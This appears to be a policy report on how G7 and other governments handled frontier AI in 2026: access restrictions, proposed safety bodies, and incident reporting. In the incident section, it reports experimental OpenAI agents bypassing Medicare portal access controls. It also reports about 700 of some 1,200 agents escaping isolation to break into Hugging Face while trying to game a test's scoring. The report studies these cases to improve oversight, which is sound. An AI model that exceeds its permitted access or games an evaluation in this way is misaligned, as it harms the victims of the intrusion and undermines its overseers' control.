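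Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis came, as did the heads of smaller developers from the other six countries. According to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026), Alexandr Wang of Meta and Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce also attended. President Trump brought his secretaries of state and the treasury, as well as Howard Lutnick, whose Commerce Department had issued the order against Anthropic.

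The press was not in the room, so Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) drew on interviews and readouts from five people who were. Trump sat next to Altman and opposite Amodei, and at one point talked about the ceasefire with Iran. Speakers mentioned China several times, and the fear of losing to it seems to have kept the meeting friendly.

Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, told Politico that nobody had addressed the suspension of Anthropic's models "head-on" and that they had talked instead about how much countries' supply chains depend on one another. But Emmanuel Macron told reporters that he had forcefully urged the United States not to keep the most advanced AI to itself, the Associated Press reported. Both accounts could be true if Macron spoke in general terms in that discussion, or made his plea in another conversation. Trump said afterwards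 that it had been "a great meeting on AI" and that his administration's talks with Anthropic were "going fine".

### What the leaders put in writing

At the end of the summit, Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, listed nine statements that the G7 leaders had adopted unanimously. Their subjects ranged from cancer to migrant smuggling, and none of the nine was about frontier AI. The leaders dealt with it in a single paragraph of the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), where they gave officials three tasks:

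- Finance ministers and central bank governors are to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, including for the financial sector, productivity and jobs. They are to involve financial supervisors, large financial institutions and technology companies.
- The G7 cyber expert group, which brings together specialists from finance ministries, central banks and regulators, is to share more information and identify good practice, "as appropriate".
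- Cybersecurity agencies are to talk more with the institutions in existing G7 groups.

The leaders made no commitment on frontier models. They set no deadline for the officials, and wrote nothing about testing models before release or about who may use them. In the same paragraph, they used firmer wording on quantum technology, saying they "remain committed" to securing its supply chains. A Reuters report in The Straits Times described the AI passage as a pledge of closer coordination, which somewhat overstates it.

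In a passage about energy and trade, the leaders also called on all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions". The American restriction on Anthropic's models was then five days old, but the leaders did not apply the principle to AI.

Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, reports that the leaders unanimously agreed on "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. Those words are not in the growth statement. They may come from the leaders' call on children's safety online, the only other digital text among the nine. If so, they probably concern risks to children rather than cyber attacks.

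Macron described a much larger agreement than the written one. He told the press that the leaders had agreed to build a platform on which democracies would set common standards and share information about security, and that ministers would meet in September to finalise it. The growth statement does not mention a platform, so any government that later disliked the idea could say it had never agreed to one in writing.

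### What the participants asked for

Several of the best-known proposals from the lunch are attributed only to unnamed people who knew about the discussions. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, and Quartz (2026) both relayed a CNBC report based on these sources, so the two articles do not confirm each other.

| Participant | Position | Source |
|---|---|---|
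| Emmanuel Macron, France | Regulate frontier models through a platform of democracies, without nationalist limits on access | Press conference |
| Ursula von der Leyen, European Commission | Europe and the United States both gain if Europeans can safely use the best models | Public remarks |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | An international forum for testing standards and impartial analysis of risks | His speech at the lunch |
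| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | A coalition led by the United States to shape international rules | Unnamed people |
| Dario Amodei | Joint limits on chip exports to China, and shared rules on access to the strongest models | Unnamed people |
| Mark Carney, Canada | Acceptance of American leadership, with less reliance on a few suppliers | Unnamed people for the first part; his own remarks for the second |

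Altman's forum and the coalition would put different people in charge. Altman wanted "globally accepted" standards, and such a forum could admit any country willing to take part. The coalition would have a leader from the start, and Amodei's limits on chips would make it partly an alliance against China. According to Axios, Trump and his officials discussed an American-led effort to coordinate global standards, which is closer to the coalition.

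Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised how dangerous frontier models could be, but he called their response "strictly nationalist". He also warned that American companies might lose value if they could cut off customers' access at any moment. To guard against such a cutoff, he promised more money for French AI.

Von der Leyen avoided criticising the order and praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly. "We use each other's trusted technology, and our financial systems are interconnected," she said. She then called it a "mutual interest" that European citizens and companies can use the best models safely, according to ICT Business' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*. This matters to Washington in practice because, if a bank in Frankfurt can't use an American model to find its software flaws, an attack on it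 may also reach the banks it deals with in New York. Brussels accepted that serious risks could justify restrictions but argued that the restrictions should not discriminate against trusted partners, according to Euronews (2026).

Carney said in Dublin, days before the lunch, that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI". The Associated Press reported that Canada had also announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the largest AI companies. Unnamed sources said Carney supported American leadership, which is compatible with this plan because a country with an alternative can bargain for better terms inside a partnership.

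The executives' proposals also suited their businesses. American companies would supply most of the models shared by an American-led coalition. Mensch, whose company sells a European alternative, warned that American developers could become unassailable abroad by "owning the standards and enforcing them". Aidan Gomez of Cohere told the Associated Press that the G7 should produce the second most capable AI as well as the most capable, and Cohere would like to build the second. These arguments may still be right, but ministers should ask who would write each standard and whose products already meet it.

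### The trusted partners scheme

The trusted partners scheme was the most direct response to the American order. It would let selected countries or companies outside the United States use restricted American models, mainly to strengthen their cyber defences. Unnamed sources in The National (2026) also argued that sharing innovations among trusted partners would help keep China from catching up with American and European technology.

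Macron planned to press for European access and had discussed options with Amodei, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026), which cited a diplomat. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes the proposal as an attempt to reconcile American restrictions with European pressure.

It matters a great deal whether countries or companies qualify for access. If France qualified as a country, the French government could decide which hospitals and banks got the model, and would be accountable for any misuse. If only companies qualified, the United States could choose them one by one, and a French bank might receive a model that the French cybersecurity agency could not examine.

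Al Majalla expected partners to accept conditions of use and oversight that satisfied the United States, but the reports from Evian give no list. The dangers that American officials cited, and Amodei's reported proposals, suggest what such a list might contain:

- The partner vets its staff and protects its computers, so that a rival can't use its account to copy the model's abilities.
- It uses the model only for defence and keeps logs that the developer can inspect.
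- It quickly reports any way around the safeguards.
- Its government matches American limits on selling chips to China.

A careful bank could meet the first three at moderate cost. The fourth would affect a whole country's trade and would be expensive for Japan, which sells chip-making equipment to China.

The order ended 13 days after the lunch, too soon to force a decision. In mid-July, Bitter still described the trusted partner programme only as a reported initiative. The leaders' growth statement does not mention the programme, and neither does 春夏冬's detailed account of the October ministers' meeting. Access has continued to depend on separate American decisions, as Britain's testing institute found in the autumn.

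Washington could set up much of the scheme without the G7. Under Trump's executive order of 2 June, officials could add foreign agencies and banks to the partners who get a new model early. Other governments would have no say in the choice and would not know the criteria as long as the White House keeps its framework secret.

### Whether access can buy common safeguards

Supporters of the scheme can argue that it would add a penalty that the G7's code of conduct lacks, because a partner that broke the rules would lose access to the model. The United States would get better-protected models and earlier warnings of misuse, and its allies would get tools to repair their networks. They could make such a deal without passing a law.

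Most of the conditions would fall on users, which is a weakness. Careful record-keeping by a Canadian bank, for example, does not make OpenAI test its next model for longer. To get safeguards that bind developers, the allies would have to ask for something in return, such as the results of American tests or a promise of notice before a cut-off. They can insist on these only if they can refuse the offer.

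The events of June are discouraging on this point. American officials settled the matter with Anthropic alone. Allies regained access to Fable 5 without having to give anything up, but they gained no right to be notified or consulted next time.

Critics add that the scheme would deepen the dependence that made the order alarming. Al Majalla argues that it would rank allies by how much American technology each may use, and that a country could belong to the Western camp and still be excluded. A government with privileged access would also have less reason to pay for a domestic model that performs worse. Agathe Demarais of the European Council on Foreign Relations told Fortune (2026) that the two leading AI powers leave "not much space for other G7 economies" to play a driving role. An ally that stops investing may therefore find it hard to start again.

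A simple calculation, with invented numbers, helps to separate use from dependence. Suppose a health service gains €100 million a year by using an American model in place of the best domestic one, and a sudden cut-off would cost it €400 million. If *p* is the chance of a cut-off in a given year, its expected gain in millions of euros is:

> 100 − 400*p*

The American model is worth using as long as *p* is below 25%. Now suppose the service could spend €20 million a year on keeping a tested substitute ready, which would reduce the cost of a cut-off to €100 million. Its expected gain becomes:

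> 100 − 20 − 100*p*

With these numbers, a country should take the American model and also pay for the substitute if it thinks the chance of a cut-off each year, *p*, is above about 7%. A country that puts that chance at one in ten should therefore refuse a partnership that forbids it to keep a substitute.

The G7's other members seem to be doing something similar. Bitter thinks they intend to pursue both cooperation and independence, and mentions the European Union's InvestAI programme as one of several investments. Each government risks paying for a substitute for American models that is too weak for a hospital to rely on. An ally could test its substitute by running part of a public service on it for a week, before another American order forces the ally to depend on it.

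### The ministers' meeting of 20 October

Macron's platform was supposed to take shape in September. On 22 September Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said he had talked to his counterparts about setting up an AI safety organisation, as The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reported. Anne Le Hénanff, France's digital minister, later told the French Senate that she had held ministerial meetings in September and October to win support for a high-level group. Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* described the October meeting as the ministers' first since May, so the September one was probably less formal.

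The October meeting took place online, with all seven members, the European Union and the OECD. It covered AI security and the protection of children, and France issued a chair's statement on AI security. 春夏冬 worked from the provisional translation that Japan's communications ministry published.

In the statement, France divided the risks of frontier models into two groups. The first comes from the models themselves and includes cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The second comes from people misusing models for cyber attacks or to develop chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

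The ministers discussed measures that developers could take at every stage, including before a model goes on the market. According to the statement, G7 members need a coordinated approach to identifying risks and incidents and to sharing information about them. Jiji Press reported that the ministers also discussed rapid reporting and response for cyber attacks involving advanced AI, and agreed to consider common methods for assessing risks.

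France proposed building on existing bodies. The statement recommends using their work, in voluntary cooperation with developers and independent experts, and lists the international testing network, several standards organisations, the OECD's working party on AI governance and the Hiroshima reporting framework. This approach benefits Japan, which launched the Hiroshima Process and would have had to compete for influence in a new institution. Hisayuki Fujii, the Japanese minister, offered to spread the G7's approach through the Friends Group, which by August had grown to 69 countries and the European Union.

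The high-level group was one option among several for improving coordination. The G7 has four separate channels that deal with AI security:

| Channel | Who takes part |
|---|---|
| Digital and technology working group | Officials in the digital ministers' track |
| Cybersecurity working group | National cybersecurity agencies and centres |
| Cyber expert group | Finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators |
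| Ise-Shima cyber group | Officials in the foreign ministers' track |

If a frontier model helped criminals attack banks in three member countries, each channel could have part of the information, and none would be responsible for the whole response. The proposed group would coordinate the channels, especially when a serious, fast-moving incident affected several fields at once.

### Washington declines

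Le Hénanff told the Senate in early November that her effort had failed. According to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety*, which relayed a Politico report, the United States was not ready to join a statement with the other six members and asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment. A White House official, speaking anonymously, called the proposed group vaguely defined and worried about unnecessary bureaucracy. The official pointed to Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which is supposed to bring government and industry together.

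The complaint about vagueness has some basis. Under the chair's statement, the group would coordinate existing channels, which would require little more than senior officials who can reach one another quickly. Le Hénanff told the Senate that the group would also assess the safety of the most advanced models. That would require technical staff, secure computers and the consent of developers, and it might duplicate the work of the international testing network. France could have met the complaint by proposing only coordination and specifying who would sit on the group and what would trigger a meeting.

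A clearer mandate might not have been enough, because the Super Intelligence Force is an American body and the official described no way for Canada or Japan to learn about an incident. Allies that wait for an American assessment also depend on the American timetable. The request to wait will look reasonable if the United States shares the results with them in the first half of 2027. If it shares nothing, the other six members will have lost months they could have used to set up an exchange among themselves.

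In May, the G7's digital ministers issued a full joint declaration after meeting in Paris (G7, 2026), and France presented the October document as building on it. Jiji Press reported in October that the G7 had "agreed to strengthen cooperation" on AI safety. Two weeks later, it emerged that the United States, which has the most important developers, would not sign a text committing to that cooperation.

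Le Hénanff wanted to return to the talks in December, the last month of the French presidency. Until then, France would continue in Europe, using its national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, and the public research institute Inria. France also joined Canada in the wider Paris call of 9 November.

### The finance ministers' exercises

The tasks the leaders gave finance officials produced a more definite result. In October, at the International Monetary Fund's annual meetings in Bangkok, the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors agreed to run tabletop exercises on cyber attacks that use frontier AI. In these exercises, officials work through an imagined attack and decide what they would do at each point.

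The News International's *G7 finance leaders agree to simulate AI cyberattacks after IMF warning* reported that finance ministries and central banks would write the scenarios and might bring in private banks. They plan to use the results to update their response manuals and close gaps between countries. The agreement went beyond the leaders' request that finance ministers "further discuss" AI.

The Evian lunch only partly explains the exercises. The cyber expert group was already working on the subject and had published a statement on the cyber risks of AI in October 2025 (HM Treasury, 2025). The IMF and several central banks had also warned that AI-assisted attacks threatened financial stability. Finance ministers might well have arranged the exercises without a request from their leaders.

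The United States still went along with the exercises in the same month that France failed to win its support for the high-level group. The plan was probably easier to accept because it needed no new body or access to unreleased models and put no duties on American companies, and because American banks have as much to lose as banks elsewhere. Its modest demands also limit what it can do, because an exercise prepares a bank for an attack but does not make the model less useful to the attacker.

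The exercises would be more useful if they included the problem the allies discovered in June. For example, an American order could cut off a model while banks in London and Tokyo are using it to find the flaw that attackers are exploiting. Officials would then have to work out whom to call in Washington, how quickly that person could grant an exception, and what the banks should use in the meantime. The G7 could use their answers to draft the notice and access terms it never wrote down.

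### The American presidency in 2027

The United States takes over the G7 presidency from France at the end of December 2026. Its behaviour in other forums during 2026 is the best guide to how it will use the role. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported. He argued that bureaucracy and centralised control would prevent AI from leading to a brighter future.

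The United States also presided over the G20 in 2026. At the start of the talks leading up to the Miami summit, its position was that the G20 should not create anything to govern AI, according to The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*. Lutnick and Kratsios hosted the opening session and invited Altman, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk to an event normally for governments. Canada had signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety.

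A new G7 body for AI safety therefore looks unlikely in 2027, but the United States could still put AI on the agenda. Trump's officials discussed American-led standards at Evian, and the G7 presidency would let them propose their own text. They may oppose an institution in which six other governments have a say but welcome common rules that American agencies and companies write. Amodei and Hassabis reportedly asked for something similar in June, and Mensch warned against it.

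The other members would then have to decide how much of an American draft to accept. A common test for dangerous cyber abilities could help all of them, even if American officials designed it. They should be more careful about signing a standard that only American models can meet, or that makes access depend on terms the United States can change on its own. Because the G7 works by consensus, Canada or France can refuse such a standard, just as the United States refused the high-level group.

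They can also protect the cyber expert group and the finance ministers' exercises, which already exist and do not depend on a new agreement among digital ministers. The American Treasury has a direct interest in both. A government that wants to keep exchanging information about dangerous models in 2027 is more likely to succeed through these channels than by trying to revive Le Hénanff's proposal under an American chair.

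## Responding when an incident crosses borders

In a real incident, a government must first learn that something has happened, whereas officials in a tabletop exercise know from the start that an attack is under way. It must then establish the facts, contain the harm, warn other states, question the company and require changes. If the developer is abroad, the government depends on the company for much of this, as Australia found in September 2026.

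### An agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was running an experimental agent without the full safeguards of its public products. The company had asked it to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It got around the portal's access controls, read public and non-public files, and wrote to the server.

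The direct harm appears to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, called the implications minor. But OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, learned of the breach from an email. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the sequence from almost 100 pages of messages that the government tabled in parliament:

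| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia at 2.42 am |
| 11 September | Staff find the email almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the flaw is real |
| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator |

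The agent got in on 18 June US time, the date most accounts give. That was 84 days before 10 September, or 83 if both dates are in Australian time. OpenAI recorded the breach on 12 August, 55 days after the agent got in and 29 days before 10 September. The company may have found the breach slightly before recording it, so it knew for at least 29 days.

A reporting deadline could have shortened the 29 days but not the 55, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. Shortening the 55 days would take better monitoring. OpenAI found the breach only when it went back through billions of old training and evaluation runs. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later agreed with a suggestion that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

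The Australian government added a delay of its own. OpenAI had reported a "security vulnerability" to a mailbox where members of the public report security flaws, so whoever opened the message had to realise that the sender was also the intruder. After an earlier audit by the Australian National Audit Office, Services Australia had agreed to ten recommendations on handling cyber incidents, and 82% of government bodies had rated themselves as having a response plan, but such plans are of little use while the warning is in a general inbox. The two sides had a better line of communication. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met Sam Altman about a week before the email arrived, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

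### The deadlines in Europe and California

The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. California's SB 53 allows 15 days for a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Each period starts when the developer learns of the incident, so none covers the first 55 days.

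| | Time allowed | Last day, counting from 12 August | Would it have covered the Medicare breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 17 August | Doubtful |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 27 August | Almost certainly not |
| OpenAI's actual notice | 29 days | 10 September | |

California's definition is narrow and does not cover an agent that reads health statistics without permission. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the theft of model weights or loss of control of a model if either leads to death or injury.

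The European wording is closer, since it includes cyber attacks. OpenAI could still argue that a breach with such minor consequences wasn't serious, or that the rules don't reach an experimental model it had never put on the European market. Even if the EU rejected both arguments, OpenAI would have owed its report to the EU's AI Office, and the code doesn't require that office to tell the Australian government. In California the report goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which may share it with the federal government, but the law doesn't provide for telling a foreign victim.

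In Australia, OpenAI and Anthropic both conceded that they could choose whether to notify the government, according to a Reuters report relayed by ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*.

### What the Hugging Face break-in revealed

OpenAI had disclosed an earlier incident much faster. Between 11 and 13 July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI researchers, while OpenAI was testing how well they could carry out cyber attacks. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It made this public the next day (Sparke Helmore, *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access navigating privacy and cybersecurity risks*).

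OpenAI's speed in coming forward within a day is less impressive because the victim had already gone public. Unnamed people familiar with the investigation said in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted. OpenAI waited at least 29 days to come forward about the Medicare breach, which the victim didn't know about. The two cases suggest that a government shouldn't rely on a developer to volunteer an incident that nobody else has seen, though they can't establish a habit, and OpenAI was in the middle of a huge review when it found the Medicare breach.

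Disclosure of one incident also led companies to look for others. OpenAI found the Medicare breach during the review it began after the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and told the Australian parliament that it had found no similar breach of Australian government websites. The Australian Signals Directorate, which handles electronic intelligence and cybersecurity, published a notice about the Hugging Face break-in on 24 July (Australian Signals Directorate (2026)). Neither the directorate nor OpenAI knew then that an OpenAI agent had been inside an Australian government system five weeks earlier.

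On 26 August OpenAI published its account of the attack, and METR and another research group, Redwood, published theirs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

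Hugging Face could not have worked this out from its own servers, which recorded the intrusion but not the agents' messages and reasoning. An investigator therefore needs the developer's records as well as the victim's. Six weeks after the attack, METR's reading also gave the public an alternative to the company's account. But outsiders can do such work only if the developer gives them access.

### Questioning the company

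Albanese revealed the Medicare breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Altman he was disappointed by the slow disclosure, as Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*. The speech was in a sense a warning to other states, but it came about two weeks after the email, too late to help any of them contain the incident.

Kwon appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October, 26 days after the notice. Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon apologised and said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had looked for technical contacts because they saw the breach as a technical matter.

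The hearing produced an explanation and several public promises, more than Canada got from its first meeting with OpenAI in February. But committee members had to rely on OpenAI for most of the facts. The public learned much more about the government's delays from the messages tabled in November, at Senator Fatima Payman's request, than from the hearing. Parliament can demand papers from a ministry far more easily than from a company in San Francisco.

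OpenAI described these changes to the committee:

| What OpenAI says it changed | Who could check it |
|---|---|
| It notifies victims at once, even if it doesn't yet have all the facts | Victims know when a notice arrives, but only OpenAI knows when it found the breach |
| It monitors training in real time, and staff can stop a run that uses the internet improperly | An evaluator or auditor inside the company |
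| It is reviewing agents' test runs back to November 2025 | An auditor with access to the logs; victims could compare the findings with their own server records |
| It spends a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power on getting models to do what people intend | An auditor with access to the company's usage data |
| It is setting up an Australian taskforce on managing the risks | Australian officials, once it has members and a work plan |

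There is some early evidence for the first two. OpenAI told the government of New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours, which Kwon credited to the new monitoring. For its review, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data, and it has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. A smaller developer could hardly afford such a search, which is a good reason to make companies monitor agents as they run. Even then, detection can be slow. Britain's testing institute took three days to notice its own stray agents in July.

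Under the commitments that OpenAI and others made to the White House, auditors report to a committee of the company's board, so they won't necessarily tell the Australian government anything. The Australian committee wants independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). If such an expert had been in place in August, the government might not have had to wait for OpenAI to decide it was ready.

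### Australia's planned rules

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its own agencies. Under one of them, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that a model's users did not intend. EconoTimes pointed out that this recommendation creates no duty and sets no start date.

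Albanese went further than the recommendation and announced a new AI safety regulator (ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026)). The regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that don't notify the government "rapidly" or that refuse independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government intends to put the bill to parliament in 2027. National standards due by the end of 2026 are supposed to set out how companies should notify the government, but ministers haven't said how many hours or days "rapidly" means.

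The review also suggested a criminal offence for a company that "fails to take reasonable steps" to prevent harm its model then causes. Hacking offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended, a test that is hard to apply when nobody told the agent to break in. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, wants the people in charge to be criminally liable because fines barely affect companies this rich.

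OpenAI is not expected to face penalties for the Medicare breach. HeadTopics reported that the agent broke no current law, but no court has considered the question. The federal police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### What a shared warning system needs

Under a national law like Australia's, one government would learn about incidents on its own territory. If agents from one developer break into computers in ten countries, each government may see only one small breach. A shared system would let them see that the breaches are connected.

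Governments would first have to agree on what counts as an incident. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) separates an incident, in which an AI system contributes to actual harm such as injury or damage to property, from a hazard, which could plausibly lead to an incident. The Medicare breach could be either, depending on whether reading general statistics without permission counts as harm. A warning system would work better if it defined incidents by the agent's behaviour, so that unauthorised access counted whether or not anyone had found damage.

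It would also need grades of severity, because officials will start ignoring alerts if they receive one for every failed attempt. The grades and times below are illustrative.

| Grade | Example | Who hears, and how soon |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | An agent tries to enter a system without permission and fails | The developer's home government, in a monthly summary |
| Contained breach | An agent gets in, but has stopped and did little damage | The victim and its government, within 24 hours |
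| Emergency | Agents are attacking a vital service or several organisations, and nobody has stopped them | Every member government, by telephone, at once |

The agent's failed attempt on the first Australian health agency would have been a near miss, and its entry to the Medicare portal would have been a contained breach. A developer that logged the failed attempt in real time might have been able to prevent the breach.

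Each government must then name a contact point that answers at any hour and can reach a minister within an hour. It should be the same office for every developer, so that companies' security teams don't have to guess whom to contact. Members could test it with an unannounced message every few months.

Companies and governments will share little through such an office unless it can protect confidential facts. Cybersecurity teams already use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that show how widely a message may be shared. Red means that only the named recipients may see it, and clear means that anyone may. Officials could send the name of a vulnerable program under a red label and publish the date and general nature of the incident.

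A government that receives a warning should have a duty to pass it on within a fixed time. Without this duty, the United States, which hosts most developers, could learn of an attack on its allies and keep quiet, perhaps to protect an investigation or an American company. A G7 member might need a short delay to repair its own systems, but it shouldn't be able to extend the delay indefinitely. In October, the G7's digital ministers discussed a coordinated approach to incidents but didn't create such a duty. The Paris call's clause on warnings and the planned channel between Washington and Beijing involve different groups of countries.

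### What already exists

The OECD has done much of the groundwork. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (OECD, 2025) offers 29 criteria for describing an incident, so that reports from different countries can cover the same points. The OECD also runs a public monitor that collects incidents from the news. The monitor helps researchers follow trends, but it can't include an incident that no journalist has heard of, so the Medicare breach could not have appeared there before the end of September.

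Cybersecurity officials can pass on news of an incident quickly. National response teams exchange warnings about software flaws every day, and police in the G7 countries and many others share a 24-hour contact network for computer crime. The Australian Cyber Security Centre heard about the Medicare breach on 15 September, the day Services Australia confirmed the flaw and four days before the news reached the prime minister's office.

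These channels mostly deal with attackers who hide. In an AI incident, the developer may hold a complete record of the intruding agent's actions and can switch the agent off if it is still running. To contain the incident, responders therefore need to contact both the victim, to close the security gap, and the developer, to stop the agent and preserve the logs. Existing cybersecurity networks could handle both if they added a named contact at each frontier developer.

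### Immediate notice or a verified account

OpenAI's reason for waiting had some merit. A company that reports every suspicion will send supposed victims searching for breaches that never happened, and a mistaken public accusation can be hard to take back. Writing reports also leaves staff less time to investigate.

But a victim needs very little information to start protecting itself. If OpenAI had sent two sentences on 12 August, Services Australia could have closed the portal, saved its server logs and checked whether anyone else had used the same flaw. Instead the flaw stayed open for another month while OpenAI knew about it. Burke said attackers now need about 10 hours to exploit a newly detected flaw, down from about two and a half years. Even if his figure is far too low, 29 days was much too long. Kwon now accepts that it is "better to inform, even with partial information".

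Regulators can get both speed and accuracy by asking for several reports. The EU's cybersecurity directive, known as NIS2, requires essential services to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month of that notification. The code of practice for AI developers similarly calls for an initial report, regular updates and a final report after the developer has resolved the incident. A company should be free to correct its first report without a penalty, or its lawyers will hold the report back until every detail is certain.

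### Liability and copycats

Lawyers have another reason to delay, since a notice can become evidence in a lawsuit or prosecution. Australia's review therefore recommended exploring protection for developers that promptly report incidents and near misses. The protection would follow an existing "limited use" rule, which restricts how agencies may use information that companies give them about a cyber attack. American aviation has offered stronger protection for decades. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, as long as there was no accident or crime.

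Full immunity for AI developers that report incidents would go too far, because a company could run careless tests, report each incident and pay nothing. A better rule would protect the notice itself but leave the company liable for the damage and for poor precautions. Penalties should also be much higher for hiding an incident than for having one. Without these measures, the "failure to prevent" offence could discourage the reports that the new Australian regulator will depend on, because a company that expects prosecution may stay silent and hope the victim never notices.

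The fear of copycats is reasonable while a flaw is still open, and officials should keep the method confidential until they have fixed it. Messages between Australian officials show that they worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. Once the flaw is fixed, the risk of copycats is a weaker excuse for secrecy. Albanese has suggested that national security prevents publication of the full rapid review, but a version without the technical passages would let other governments learn from Australia's mistakes. For example, officials in Ottawa or Rome might check their own inboxes if they learned that an email in Australia went unread for 36 hours, and that detail would not help an attacker.

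## Choosing a forum wider than the G7

Australia is not in the G7, so even a well-run G7 warning system might not have alerted it to the Medicare breach. Neither is China, whose developers make some of the models that could cause the next incident. Governments have therefore also tried larger groups. On 9 November 2026, governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

### What the Paris signatories promised

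Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, to follow up on the G7 lunch in Evian. The French presidency presented the result as the first declaration to combine companies' commitments with an international response, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Heads of government signed the Paris text alongside companies, whereas only companies had signed the promises they made at Seoul in 2024.

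The signatories committed to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publishing results. They accepted responsibility according to their role, and committed that developers will be able to shut down a model even during training and internal use. They also agreed to warn one another about serious incidents.

The drafters softened all three. The table quotes the wording in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

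| Promise | Softening words | What a signatory could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Create a common framework for evaluation and risk management | "building on existing frameworks" | Carry on much as before |
| Publish findings in a standard format and a shared public repository | "non-sensitive findings"; the repository "could encompass" stress-test results | Treat every bad result as sensitive |
| Comply strictly with safety standards | Those "established or recognized by competent national authorities" | Follow no standard where the authorities have set none |
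| Support evaluation by independent experts | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", then again "as appropriate" | Decline for a particular model |
| Be able to shut models down | Operations "within their control" | Leave copies on other people's computers running |
| Share timely information on serious incidents | "We recognize the value of" doing so | Agree that sharing is valuable and stay silent |

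The shutdown promise is the developers' most useful one because it also covers unreleased models. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal before their public release, so a promise limited to released products would have missed both incidents. But the signatories set no time limit and require no trial, so a company could comply with a switch that has never been used. Officials could ask each developer when it last stopped a training run as a drill and how long that took.

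The limit to operations that a developer controls is fair, because no company can switch off a model that other people have downloaded. For downloaded models, the developers only "acknowledge" the danger that users will remove the safeguards. They mention abliteration, a way of editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests, but do not promise any specific step against it.

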